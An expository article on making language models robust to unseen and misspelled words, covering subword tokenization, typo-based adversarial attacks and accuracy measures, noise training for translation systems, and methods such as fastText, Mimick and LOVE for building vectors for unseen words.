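# Making language models robust to unseen words, misspellings and perturbed embeddings

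## How text becomes vectors, and three ways the input can go wrong

Language models are neural networks that take in text and produce more text, a translation, or a label. Neural networks work only with numbers, so every language model must first convert its input text into numbers, and many of the problems with unfamiliar or misspelled words start at this step. A model is robust if its answer stays correct when the input contains a word that never occurred in training, a typing error, or some other small disturbance. Researchers in machine translation were working on this problem by 2015.

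A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, or single characters or bytes. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the widely used model BERT). The table has one row for every entry in the model's vocabulary, a list of tokens that the designers fix before training. Training adjusts the numbers in the rows, and tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. The rest of the model works on these vectors, so spelling affects it only through the choice of rows. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists robustness to noise among the properties that depend on the tokenizer, along with spelling, arithmetic and the cost of running a model in different languages.

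### From whole words to subwords

A list of words can never be a complete vocabulary, because longer texts keep introducing new words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the usual rule of thumb, Heaps' law, which says that a text of $N$ words contains about $|V| = kN^{\beta}$ different ones. Here $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ often lies between 0.44 and 0.56, so the vocabulary grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,000 words, of which 31,000 are distinct. A trillion words of English counted by Google contain 13 million distinct forms, excluding those that occur fewer than 40 times.

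A word-level model replaces every out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word, meaning any word without its own entry, with a single placeholder called UNK. An unlisted surname, drug name and typo therefore all get the same vector. When Sennrich, Haddow and Birch wrote *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), translation models typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words, while their German training data contained 1.75 million distinct words. Word-level models are now used mostly for comparison. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark on rare words, included one that needed 131,059 entries for the larger of two training sets, even after the researchers lower-cased everything and used UNK for any word longer than five letters that was not in an English dictionary.

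Sennrich and colleagues' solution was to adapt byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994, to build a vocabulary of subwords, which are frequent pieces of words. The algorithm starts with single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the designer wants. The final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

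Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a training text of four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merges join *r* to the end mark, *l* to *o*, *lo* to *w*, and *e* to the word-final *r*. The word *lower* is not in the training text. The tokenizer splits it into letters, applies the merges in the order it learned them, and ends with *low* and a word-final *er*. Both have rows in the table, so the model does not need UNK. On a real corpus, with tens of thousands of merges, common words become single tokens and rarer ones stay in pieces.

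The same paper compared several ways of cutting up its German training text:

| Unit | Length of the text in tokens | Distinct tokens | Unknown tokens in a test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| BPE subwords | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |
| Pairs of characters | 306 million | 20,000 | 34 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |

A character-level model, which gives each letter its own row, also gets rid of UNK, but makes the text five and a half times as long. A byte-level model instead gives each byte value a row. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores an English letter as one byte and most Chinese characters as three. Since a byte has only 256 possible values, 256 rows cover every script. Most large models today run BPE on top of bytes, which, as Jurafsky and Martin note, leaves no unknown tokens. These models have vocabularies of about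 50,000 to 200,000 entries, the larger figure being the number in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some models skip the merges and take raw bytes as input.

Rare words remain a problem even without UNK, and a word can be translated worse with its own vocabulary entry than without one. Sennrich and colleagues compared two translation systems that differed only in how many words they kept whole, 50,000 or 500,000. Both split the remaining words into pairs of characters. On words between those two frequency ranks, the system with the larger list got much worse as the words got rarer. It recovered past rank 500,000, where it also used character pairs. A word at rank 50,000 occurred 60 times in the training text, but a word at rank 500,000 occurred only twice, which is evidently too few times to train a row of the embedding table.

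Subword pieces help because they occur more often than whole words, but familiar pieces don't always add up to the right meaning. One of the BPE systems split the English word *asinine* into *as*, *in* and *ine* and produced the German-looking *Asinin*, a reasonable guess for a loanword, but the correct translation is *dumm*. On a score that counts correct words in the output, the better BPE system reached 41.8% for rare words and 58.5% for all words. A comparable word-level system with UNK scored 20.4% on rare words, so subwords closed a good part of the gap between rare words and all words, but not all of it. The gap is probably wider outside English, because tokenizers that learn mostly from English text split other languages into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin show a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence that becomes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation becomes 18. They warn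 that such fragments can represent meaning poorly.

### One slip in "misspelling"

Many robustness experiments use BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has a subword tokenizer named WordPiece. To split a new word, BPE replays its merges, whereas WordPiece looks for the longest match in its vocabulary, as *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models for Binary Code* (2025) explains. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) gives an example of how a typo changes the split. WordPiece splits *misspelling* into *miss*, *##pel* and *##ling*, where *##* marks a piece that continues a word. When the second *s* and the *p* are swapped, it splits the resulting *mispselling* into *mi*, *##sp*, *##sell* and *##ing*.

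The two sequences have no tokens in common. The network therefore receives four new vectors in place of the original three, and one of the new tokens happens to spell *sell*. Nine of the eleven letters are still in their original places, and a character-level or byte-level model receives this mostly unchanged sequence as input. A word-level model with no entry for the typo replaces it with UNK.

Some typos do less damage than this, depending on where they fall in the word and what the vocabulary contains. In the toy BPE vocabulary above, *lwoer* becomes *l*, *w*, *o* and *er*. The swap prevents *l* from merging with *o*, which also prevents the later merge that needed *lo*, but *e* and *r* still merge.

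### Unseen words, misspelled words and moved vectors

A correctly spelled word that is new to the model still carries information in its parts. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare German tokens, of which 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a competent translator could work out most of them from smaller units. The problem with such words is a gap in what the model has learned, and the text contains no error to correct.

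A misspelled word poses the opposite problem. The model may have learned the intended word well, but the letters no longer lead to the right rows, so the task is to recover the word. Sometimes the misspelled word alone is not enough to do this, because the typo produces another real word, as when one changed letter turns the German *nacht* (night) into *nackt* (naked). In 2017 Facebook's translation system mistook an Arabic word for another that differs by one character, and translated "good morning" as "attack them". *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) reports that this led to a wrongful arrest. Typos still harm newer models, and in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) they harmed the 28 more accurate open-weight models more than lower-casing, missing punctuation or swapped words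 did.

Many papers call both unseen and misspelled words OOV, and a word-level model cannot tell them apart because it replaces both with UNK. But a fix for one can harm the other. A spelling corrector that repairs typos may also change a correctly spelled rare word. Chen and colleagues give the example of *aleph* turning into *alpha*, which could ruin a mathematical statement.

The third disturbance changes the vectors and leaves the text alone. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) added the change to the word embeddings instead. A vector $v$ becomes $v + \delta$, where the length of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. The new vector may not match any row of the table, so there may be no text that would produce it. But because vectors can be changed gradually,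 researchers can use calculus to compute which direction of movement worsens the model's predictions most, and train against it. It is far from obvious whether such training helps with typos, since the swap in *misspelling* replaced three vectors with four different ones instead of moving them slightly.

### Accident and attack

A typing error falls where it falls, while an adversary gets to choose. To see how much there is to choose from, one needs a rule for which changes count as small. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, use this one: in every word of a sentence the attacker may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, so long as the first and last letters stay put. Write $B(x_i)$ for the permitted versions of the word $x_i$, including the word itself. The set of permitted versions of a sentence $x$ with $L$ words is then

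$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In the sentence "the movie was miserable", the word *the* has 78 versions: 51 with an extra letter, 25 with another letter for the *h*, one without the *h*, and the original. *Was* also has 78, *movie* has 182 and *miserable* has 390. Each word's version can be chosen independently, so there are 78 × 78 × 182 × 390 = 431,842,320 possible sentences. If one in a million of these misled a classifier, an attacker would need to find only one of more than 400 harmful sentences, but a tester who tried a few hundred sentences at random would almost certainly miss them all.

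When a perturbation moves a vector, the allowed set is the ball $B(x, \varepsilon)$, which contains every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original vector $x$. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes an adversary that searches this ball for the points with the worst prediction.

How well an attacker can search depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the model and see its answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case.

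Ebrahimi and colleagues show what the extra knowledge buys. Their target was a character-level translation system. Inside it, each letter is a row of zeros with a single one in the place for that letter, and the white-box attacker computes how the model's error $J$ responds to each of those places. The estimated rise in error from replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

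One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement of every letter in the sentence. The estimate is rough (its rank correlation with the true rise was 0.61) but good enough to rank the candidates.

A white-box attacker's advantage can disappear when the system is fragile. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one edit per word and measured German-to-English translations by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Letters chosen by the white-box attacker lowered the score to 4.50, and random letters lowered it to 6.87. When the edits were swaps of neighbouring letters, random swaps did slightly more harm, lowering the score to 4.74, compared with 4.94 for the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker did far better when the task was to remove one particular word from the translation and leave the rest unchanged. Ebrahimi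 and colleagues call their random editor a black-box adversary, but it is a weak one, because an outsider who can send thousands of queries can also search for harmful edits.

### Three accuracies

Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an input and $y$ the right answer, and let $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all test examples. Jones and colleagues define three measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right:

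$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y].$$

Attack accuracy is the share still right after one particular attack $a$ has searched $B(x)$ and put forward its best find, $a(x)$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f; a) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y].$$

Robust accuracy is the share that stays right under every change in the set:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y].$$

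The minimum makes robust accuracy strict, since the sentence scores 0 if the model gets even one of its 431 million versions wrong. Robust accuracy is also never higher than attack accuracy, for any attack, because the version the attack finds is a member of $B(x)$ and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members.

Someone might test a classifier on ten sentences, first with a quick attack that tries a hundred changes to each sentence, then with a longer attack that tries a hundred thousand, and finally by checking every change in $B(x)$.

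| Sentences | Unaltered | Quick attack | Longer attack | Every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 to 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The classifier is the same in every column, and only the search differs. A researcher who stopped after the quick attack would report 60%, twice the true figure, and sentence 4 would have passed both attacks. A defence can raise its attack accuracy without becoming more robust if it only makes harmful changes harder for that attack to find. NIST notes that researchers in this field have a history of publishing defences based on tests with weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

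For most models, nobody can compute robust accuracy because the set of possible perturbed inputs is too large to check, and for moved vectors it is infinite. Some researchers therefore prove a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which may be well below the true value. The true value lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest attack accuracy anyone has found. Jones and colleagues built a system for which the full check is feasible. Averaged over six language tasks, its standard accuracy was 76.1%, its attack accuracy was 73.4% and its robust accuracy was 71.3%.

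## Training a translation system on noisy text

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three translation systems on misspelled text, and all three failed badly. Two of them worked from letters, which should cope with typos better than working from subwords because a typo leaves most of a word's letters in place. Belinkov and Bisk then tried to fix the problem by training on misspelled text. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. The systems are long out of date, but researchers who study noise training still dispute the results.

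### Three systems and five kinds of error

All three systems translated into English. Char2char uses single characters as both input and output. Nematus, a toolkit that had done well in translation competitions, used BPE subwords. For these two, Belinkov and Bisk used pretrained German and Czech models. They trained the third system, charCNN, on transcripts of TED talks, with 235,000 sentences in French, 210,000 in German and 122,000 in Czech.

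CharCNN still handles text word by word, but it computes each input word's vector from its letters instead of looking it up in a table. A misspelled word therefore gets a vector in the same way as any other. Each letter has an embedding of 25 numbers. The model has 1,000 filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides along the word, covering six letters at a time, and gives a high value wherever the letters match a pattern it learned in training, such as a common ending. The model keeps each filter's highest value and passes these 1,000 values to the rest of the network to represent the word.

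Belinkov and Bisk wrote programs to add four kinds of synthetic noise. *Swap* exchanges two neighbouring letters, so that *noise* becomes *nosie*. *Middle* shuffles the letters between the first and last (*nisoe*), and *random* shuffles the whole word (*iones*). *Keyboard* replaces one letter with one from an adjacent key (*noide*). Each program altered every word it could, except that swap and middle skipped words of fewer than four letters.

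Natural errors were harder to get, because Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations. They instead built a lookup table for each language from pairs of misspelled and corrected words. The French pairs came from Wikipedia's edit histories, the Czech ones from essays by language learners, and the German ones from both kinds of source. The French table lists 65,156 words with an average of 2.7 misspellings each, while the German one has only 1,344 words with an average of 2.5. They then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry, picking at random if it had several misspellings. Even the small German table covered 40% of the words in the test talks.

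### How far the scores fell

These are the German BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, for systems that had trained only on clean text:

| Test text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 29.97 | 34.22 |
| Natural errors | 14.02 | 12.68 | 10.68 |
| Swap | 9.25 | 5.68 | 3.39 |
| Middle | 8.37 | 5.46 | 5.16 |
| Keyboard | 6.40 | 2.96 | 0.61 |
| Random | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

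In French, charCNN's score fell from 42.54 to 17.42 on natural errors and to 8.26 on keyboard typos. The two letter-based systems held up better than Nematus in German, but a score of 6 is too low to be useful. Natural errors look milder than typos in the table mainly because they affected about two words in five, while typos affected nearly every word.

People handle scrambled text much better than translation systems do. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German speaker a scrambled internet meme claiming that the order of letters inside a word doesn't matter, and the speaker translated it without trouble. CharCNN's translation included the phrase "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

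A spell checker recovered only a small part of the loss. Belinkov and Bisk ran the naturally misspelled text through Google's checker, accepted its first suggestions, and passed the result to Google Translate. The score for French rose from 16.7 to 21.4, against 43.3 for clean text, and the score for German rose from 18.6 to 25.0, against 38.7. Czech got slightly worse, falling from 12.3 to 11.2. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often suggested many of them with no good way to choose.

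### Averaging the letters

One remedy was to build a model that cannot notice scrambling. Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar represents a word $w$ with letters $c_1, \dots, c_n$ by the average of the letters' embeddings $e(c_i)$:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i).$$

Summing character vectors gives the same result in any order, so *noise*, *nosie* and *iones* all get the same vector, and the model scores the same on scrambled text as on clean text. Its score in French was 34.26, far above charCNN's 1.71 on fully shuffled words but about 8 points below charCNN's score on clean text.

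A drawback is that different words also merge, as *listen* and *silent* do. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often this happens in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1.27% of its distinct words share all their letters with another word, but these include *who*, *how* and *with*, and together they account for some 36 million of the corpus's about 100 million words. Context usually shows which word was meant. When they blanked out such a word and let BERT choose between the candidates, it chose correctly 97% of the time. However, the rest of each sentence was correctly spelled, so accuracy would probably be lower on text in which every word is scrambled.

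Averaging does not help with errors that change the letters themselves. MeanChar scored 4.27 on French keyboard typos and 12.58 on natural errors, both worse than charCNN. In Czech it scored only 3.73 even on clean text, perhaps because Czech expresses so much of its grammar through word endings. Training meanChar on noisy text gave erratic results. One French version scored about 3 on every test, so low that the training run may have failed.

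### Training on the errors

The other remedy left charCNN unchanged and altered its training data. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a fixed noisy copy of the same size. For mixtures of noise, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. They call the method black-box adversarial training, but it does not search for the errors that harm the model most. It is closer to data augmentation, except that the noisy sentences replaced the originals instead of being added to them.

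The French results show what each kind of training bought:

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Middle | Random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Middle | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Random | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
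| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Random + keyboard | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Random + keyboard + natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Every model did well on the noise it had trained on, and the model trained on keyboard typos scored slightly higher on them than on clean text. Training on one kind of noise helped with another mainly when both were kinds of scrambling. Training on the harsher kinds fully protected a model against the milder ones, while training on swaps gave partial protection against middle shuffles (33.64, compared with 9.71 without noise training) and almost none against random shuffles. Other combinations gave almost no protection, and training on random shuffles lowered the score on keyboard typos to 3.11, from 8.26 for the model trained on clean text. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) also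 tested models on noise that differed from the training noise, and Belinkov and Bisk describe the trends as similar to their own.

Only the model trained on a mixture of random, keyboard and natural noise got a usable score on every test set. This training lowered its score on clean text by 5.57 points, and the model did somewhat worse on each type of noise than one trained on that type alone.

These results apply to deliberate attacks as well as accidental errors. An adversary who learned that a system had trained on shuffled words could send it keyboard typos instead, without having to search for the most harmful one. Training on a mix of noise types protects against those the designer anticipated, but may leave the system vulnerable to others.

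### What the filters learned

It is odd that charCNN could learn to read shuffled words at all, because its filters look for letters in a particular order. Belinkov and Bisk's explanation is that a filter can give up on order. If its weights are the same at all six positions, it simply adds up the letters, much as meanChar does. They measured how far each trained model had gone in this direction. Write $w_{k,p,d}$ for the weight that filter $k$ gives to embedding dimension $d$ at position $p$. For each of the 25 dimensions they computed

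$$s_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \mathrm{Var}\,(w_{k,1,d}, \dots, w_{k,6,d}),$$

which is zero when every filter ignores order.

In the model trained on random shuffles, these variances were much smaller than in any other model and nearly the same in all 25 dimensions, so that model had more or less learned to average. The models trained on keyboard or natural noise had large variances, and the model trained on a mixture fell in between. Belinkov and Bisk suspected that some filters in the mixed model specialise in scrambled words and others in typos. This may be right, but their measurement can't confirm it, because the average over 1,000 filters would also fall in the middle if every filter had moderate variances.

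### What real misspellings look like

No model trained only on synthetic noise scored above 18.71 on French natural errors, barely more than the 17.42 of a model trained without noise. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German misspellings by hand. Some 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* or *gekrigt* for *gekriegt*. Another 32% left out a letter, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren*. The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, added letters and a few unusual errors. The percentages are rough because the sample is so small, but letter swaps were clearly a minority.

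All four synthetic noises shuffle letters or replace one with another, without adding or dropping any. A model trained only on these noises would get no examples of added or dropped letters, which made up about a third of the sample.

### The same misspellings in training and testing

The natural-noise column has its own weakness: the training and test errors came from the same lookup table, so a model could do well by memorising it. This would probably have been easy in German. The German table holds about 1,344 × 2.5 = 3,360 misspellings, which replaced 37% of the 4 million words in the training talks, or nearly 1.5 million words. Each misspelling therefore occurred about 440 times in training on average. The same calculation gives about 60 times for Czech and 12 for French. Misspellings of rare words occurred less often, but they also make up less of the test.

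Belinkov and Bisk noticed the overlap and checked whether it lowered the share of test words that were missing from the training text. The share was similar with and without natural errors. This rules out one unfair advantage, but it also means that most of the misspelled words in the test had already appeared in the training text.

The scores suggest that the models trained on natural errors memorised the misspellings. The German model scored 34.59 on misspelled text and only 25.79 on clean text, and the French and Czech models also did better on misspelled text. Because the program replaced every word that had an entry in the list of misspellings, the model rarely saw those words spelled correctly, and it seems to have learned the misspellings as the normal forms. Keyboard noise also altered nearly every word, but differently each time, and the models trained on it did about equally well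 on typos and on clean text. The 36.00 in the French table therefore shows that charCNN can learn a list of common misspellings, but how well it would handle real misspellings that were not on the list is unknown. Testing this would require keeping part of the list out of training.

### Later work on noise training

Two years later, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained on synthetic errors and used natural ones only for testing, so the model could not have memorised the misspellings. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each of the others a character deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, with new random errors on every pass through the data. On German text with as many natural errors as their list allowed (39% of words), this training raised the score from 12.49 to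 23.34, recovering about half of the points lost to the errors. The score on clean text fell by 0.67 points. The training recovered 28% of the loss on French and 21% on Czech.

Synthetic noise can help with real misspellings if it includes the right errors. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the German mixture, the score dropped from 23.34 to 14.96, but leaving out swaps lowered the score by only 0.27. These results fit Belinkov and Bisk's hand count well.

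The gain shrinks quickly at realistic error rates, though. With natural errors in 2.44% of German words, noise training added 0.22 points, less than it lost on clean text. It also made little difference on Reddit posts, where misspellings are a small part of what makes the text unusual. Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained a system on random misspellings, grammar slips, swear words and emoticons in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, and its score on French Reddit posts fell from 14.42 to 13.53. They raised the score to 20.49 by translating formal French into English and back with models that had learned from Reddit, which made the sentences sloppier in a Reddit-like way. Because those models had learned from real posts, much of the gain may come from slang and style.

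Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, avoided the shared lookup table in another way, by using separate files to make the training noise and the test noise. They used collections of corrected writing to estimate how often people make each type of error. Training on noisy text helped their Czech-to-English system, which had plenty of data. For tasks with little training data, correcting the text first worked better.

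Belinkov and Bisk suggested making synthetic noise from the sounds of words, and *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Vietnamese speech. Its translation system receives transcripts from a speech recogniser, which tends to confuse syllables that sound alike. When trained on clean text alone, the system scored 26.25 BLEU on transcripts from the better of two recognisers. Adding sentences with random wrong syllables raised the score to 27.45. Using similar-sounding syllables instead raised it to 28.29 and slightly improved results on clean text. Training only on the recogniser's real mistakes gave 28.06 but lowered the clean-text score by 1.04 points. Belinkov and Bisk found the same trade-off with natural errors, but theirs was much more severe.

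Meanwhile, translation models became more robust without special training against noise. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, estimated how much quality a system would lose if every word had a pair of letters swapped. They used COMET, a learned quality score on which good systems reach almost 90. From English to French, a conventional system with 233 million parameters would lose 71 points, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, would lose fewer than 5. None of the open models they tested had special training against noise. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since two multilingual models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters differed widely in robustness. Spelling correction is now much less useful as a result. In the same language pair, a neural corrector raised the conventional system's score by more than 40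 points when at least half the words had errors, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score.

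## Building vectors for words the model has never seen

Belinkov and Bisk made their translation system cope with misspellings by retraining the whole system on noisy text. It takes less computation to keep the trained model and only supply vectors for the words it lacks. Researchers tried to compute these vectors from spelling, since a word's letters are available even when nothing else is known about it. They began with word-level models around 2016 and later extended the idea to BERT.

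### Adding up pieces of a word

*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, a program that trains word vectors. It builds on skip-gram, which adjusts each word's vector to predict the words that tend to occur nearby. Skip-gram treats every word as a separate item, so nothing it learns about the German *Tennis* carries over to *Tischtennis* (table tennis). FastText also learns a vector for every character n-gram, a run of $n$ neighbouring characters, for $n$ from three to six. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the 3-grams of *where* as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. The angle brackets mark the start and end of the word, and they distinguish the 3-gram `her` from the word *her*, which becomes `<her>`.

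Let $G(w)$ be the set of n-grams in the word $w$, together with the word itself, and let $z_g$ be the vector of n-gram $g$. The word's vector is then the sum

$$v(w) = \sum_{g \in G(w)} z_g.$$

A new word has no entry of its own, but most of its n-grams have occurred in other words, so fastText can build a vector for it by adding up the n-gram vectors. Storing these vectors takes extra memory. Bojanowski and colleagues allowed 2 million slots for n-gram vectors of 300 numbers each, and a fixed formula assigns n-grams to slots, so some unrelated n-grams share a vector.

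The evaluation of fastText compared the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how alike the words are. On one set of German word pairs, the rank correlation rose from 61 (out of 100) for skip-gram to 70 for fastText. When fastText gave unseen words a zero vector instead of building one, the correlation was only 64, so most of the gain came from the vectors it built for those words. On rare English words the correlation rose from 43 to 47, but it fell slightly on common ones.

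The n-grams helped mainly with grammar. On grammatical analogies, such as *banana* is to *bananas* as *cat* is to *cats*, accuracy in Czech rose from 52.8% to 77.8%. On analogies about meaning, such as matching capitals with countries, accuracy in German fell from 66.5% to 62.3%.

### Copying a finished table

FastText has to learn its vectors from a large body of text. Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2017), in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs*, showed how to start from someone else's finished embedding table, without the text behind it. Their model, Mimick, treats each word in the table as a training example, with the spelling as the input and the vector as the right answer. One small network reads the letters from left to right and another from right to left. A third turns their final states into a predicted vector $f(w)$. Training minimises the squared distance between this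 prediction and the word's real vector $e_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f(w) - e_w \rVert_2^2.$$

Afterwards Mimick can produce a vector for any string of letters. Pinter and colleagues looked up which known words lay closest to some of these new vectors:

| New word | Nearest known words |
|---|---|
| *developiong* | *compromising, inflating, shrinking, straining* |
| *corssing* | *slicing, swaying, pounding, grasping* |
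| *lawnmower* | *tradesman, bookmaker, postman, hairdresser* |
| *flatfish* | *slimy, jerky, watery, glassy, wrinkle* |

Pinter and colleagues count the first two as evidence of robustness to typos, but neither *developing* nor *crossing* is on the list. Mimick captured the *-ing* ending of both words but not which words they were. Pinter and colleagues also write that "semantics are not learned well".

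Grammatical information is enough for some tasks, such as labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In Russian, using Mimick's vectors instead of UNK for unseen words raised a tagger's accuracy from 92.59% to 95.21%. In English, accuracy rose less, from 93.39% to 94.04%. With plenty of labelled text, a tagger that learned its own letter-based vectors usually did slightly better, so Mimick was most useful where such text was scarce.

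*Generalizing Word Embeddings using Bag of Subwords* (2018) kept Mimick's goal of matching a finished table of word vectors but went back to using n-gram vectors. The resulting word vectors were better, but the model was much bigger. In a later comparison, it had 500 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and Mimick had 9 million.

### Pulling misspellings towards the right word

Neither fastText nor Mimick ever learns that a particular string is a misspelling of a particular word. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, added this to fastText. They started from search queries that Facebook users had corrected themselves, estimated how often people type one letter in place of another, and had a program generate 20 million pairs of a misspelling and its correct word. Their training loss is

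$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{fastText}} + \alpha\,\frac{|T|}{|M|}\,L_{\text{spelling}},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of words in the training text and $|M|$ the number of pairs. The fraction stops the larger dataset from drowning out the smaller one. The spelling loss adds up the n-gram vectors of the misspelling, then pulls the sum towards the correct word's vector and away from those of randomly chosen words. The setting $\alpha$ decides how much spelling counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ the method is plain fastText.

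Misspellings did move closer to their corrections, but this helped other programs less than one might expect. Edizel and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on clean text and tested it on text in which every word was misspelled. It scored 30.47 out of 100 with fastText vectors, and between 28.52 and 32.57 with the new ones, depending on $\alpha$. Misspelling the training text too helped far more than changing the vectors, raising the score to 79.71 with fastText vectors and at best 81.17 with the new ones.

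Selby, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Embeddings via Distributions*, later tested these vectors on six sentence classification tasks. The vectors did worse than an ordinary, unprotected model on four of the tasks when 20% of words had random edits, but better on four when the misspellings came from Edizel and colleagues' own published list. Part of that benefit probably came from having seen the same errors in training, as with Belinkov and Bisk's lookup tables.

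### How LOVE works

Chen and colleagues wanted vectors as good as fastText's from a model closer in size to Mimick, and they wanted to use those vectors with BERT. Like Mimick, their system, LOVE (Learning Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings), learns to reproduce an existing table of word vectors from the words' spelling, but almost every part of it is different.

LOVE takes a word's letters and its WordPiece subwords as input. For *misspelling*, these are the eleven letters plus *miss*, *##pel* and *##ling*. Subwords often match meaningful parts of a word, and a typo leaves most of the letters unchanged. N-grams are also robust to typos, but *misspelling* has 24 of them between three and five letters long, and most are of little use.

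Two attention layers then process this sequence. An attention layer replaces each item's vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence. In the first layer, which Chen and colleagues call positional attention, the weights depend only on where the items stand:

$$\mathrm{PA}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PP^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W^{V}.$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector of one letter or subword, each row of $P$ is a fixed vector for one position, $d$ is the length of these vectors, and $W^V$ is a learned matrix. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Nearby positions have similar rows in $P$, so the first layer averages each item mainly with its immediate neighbours, producing something like a three-item n-gram. The second layer is ordinary self-attention, whose weights depend on what the items are. It can link parts that are far apart, such as *mis*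 at the start and *ing* at the end.

For training, LOVE takes a word from the table, usually alters it, and computes a vector $u$ for the altered version. This vector should be close to the original word's vector $u^+$ and far from the vectors $u^-$ of other words. Mimick's squared distance covers only the first of these aims. LOVE uses a contrastive loss, which covers both:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau} + \sum_{u^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^-)/\tau}}.$$

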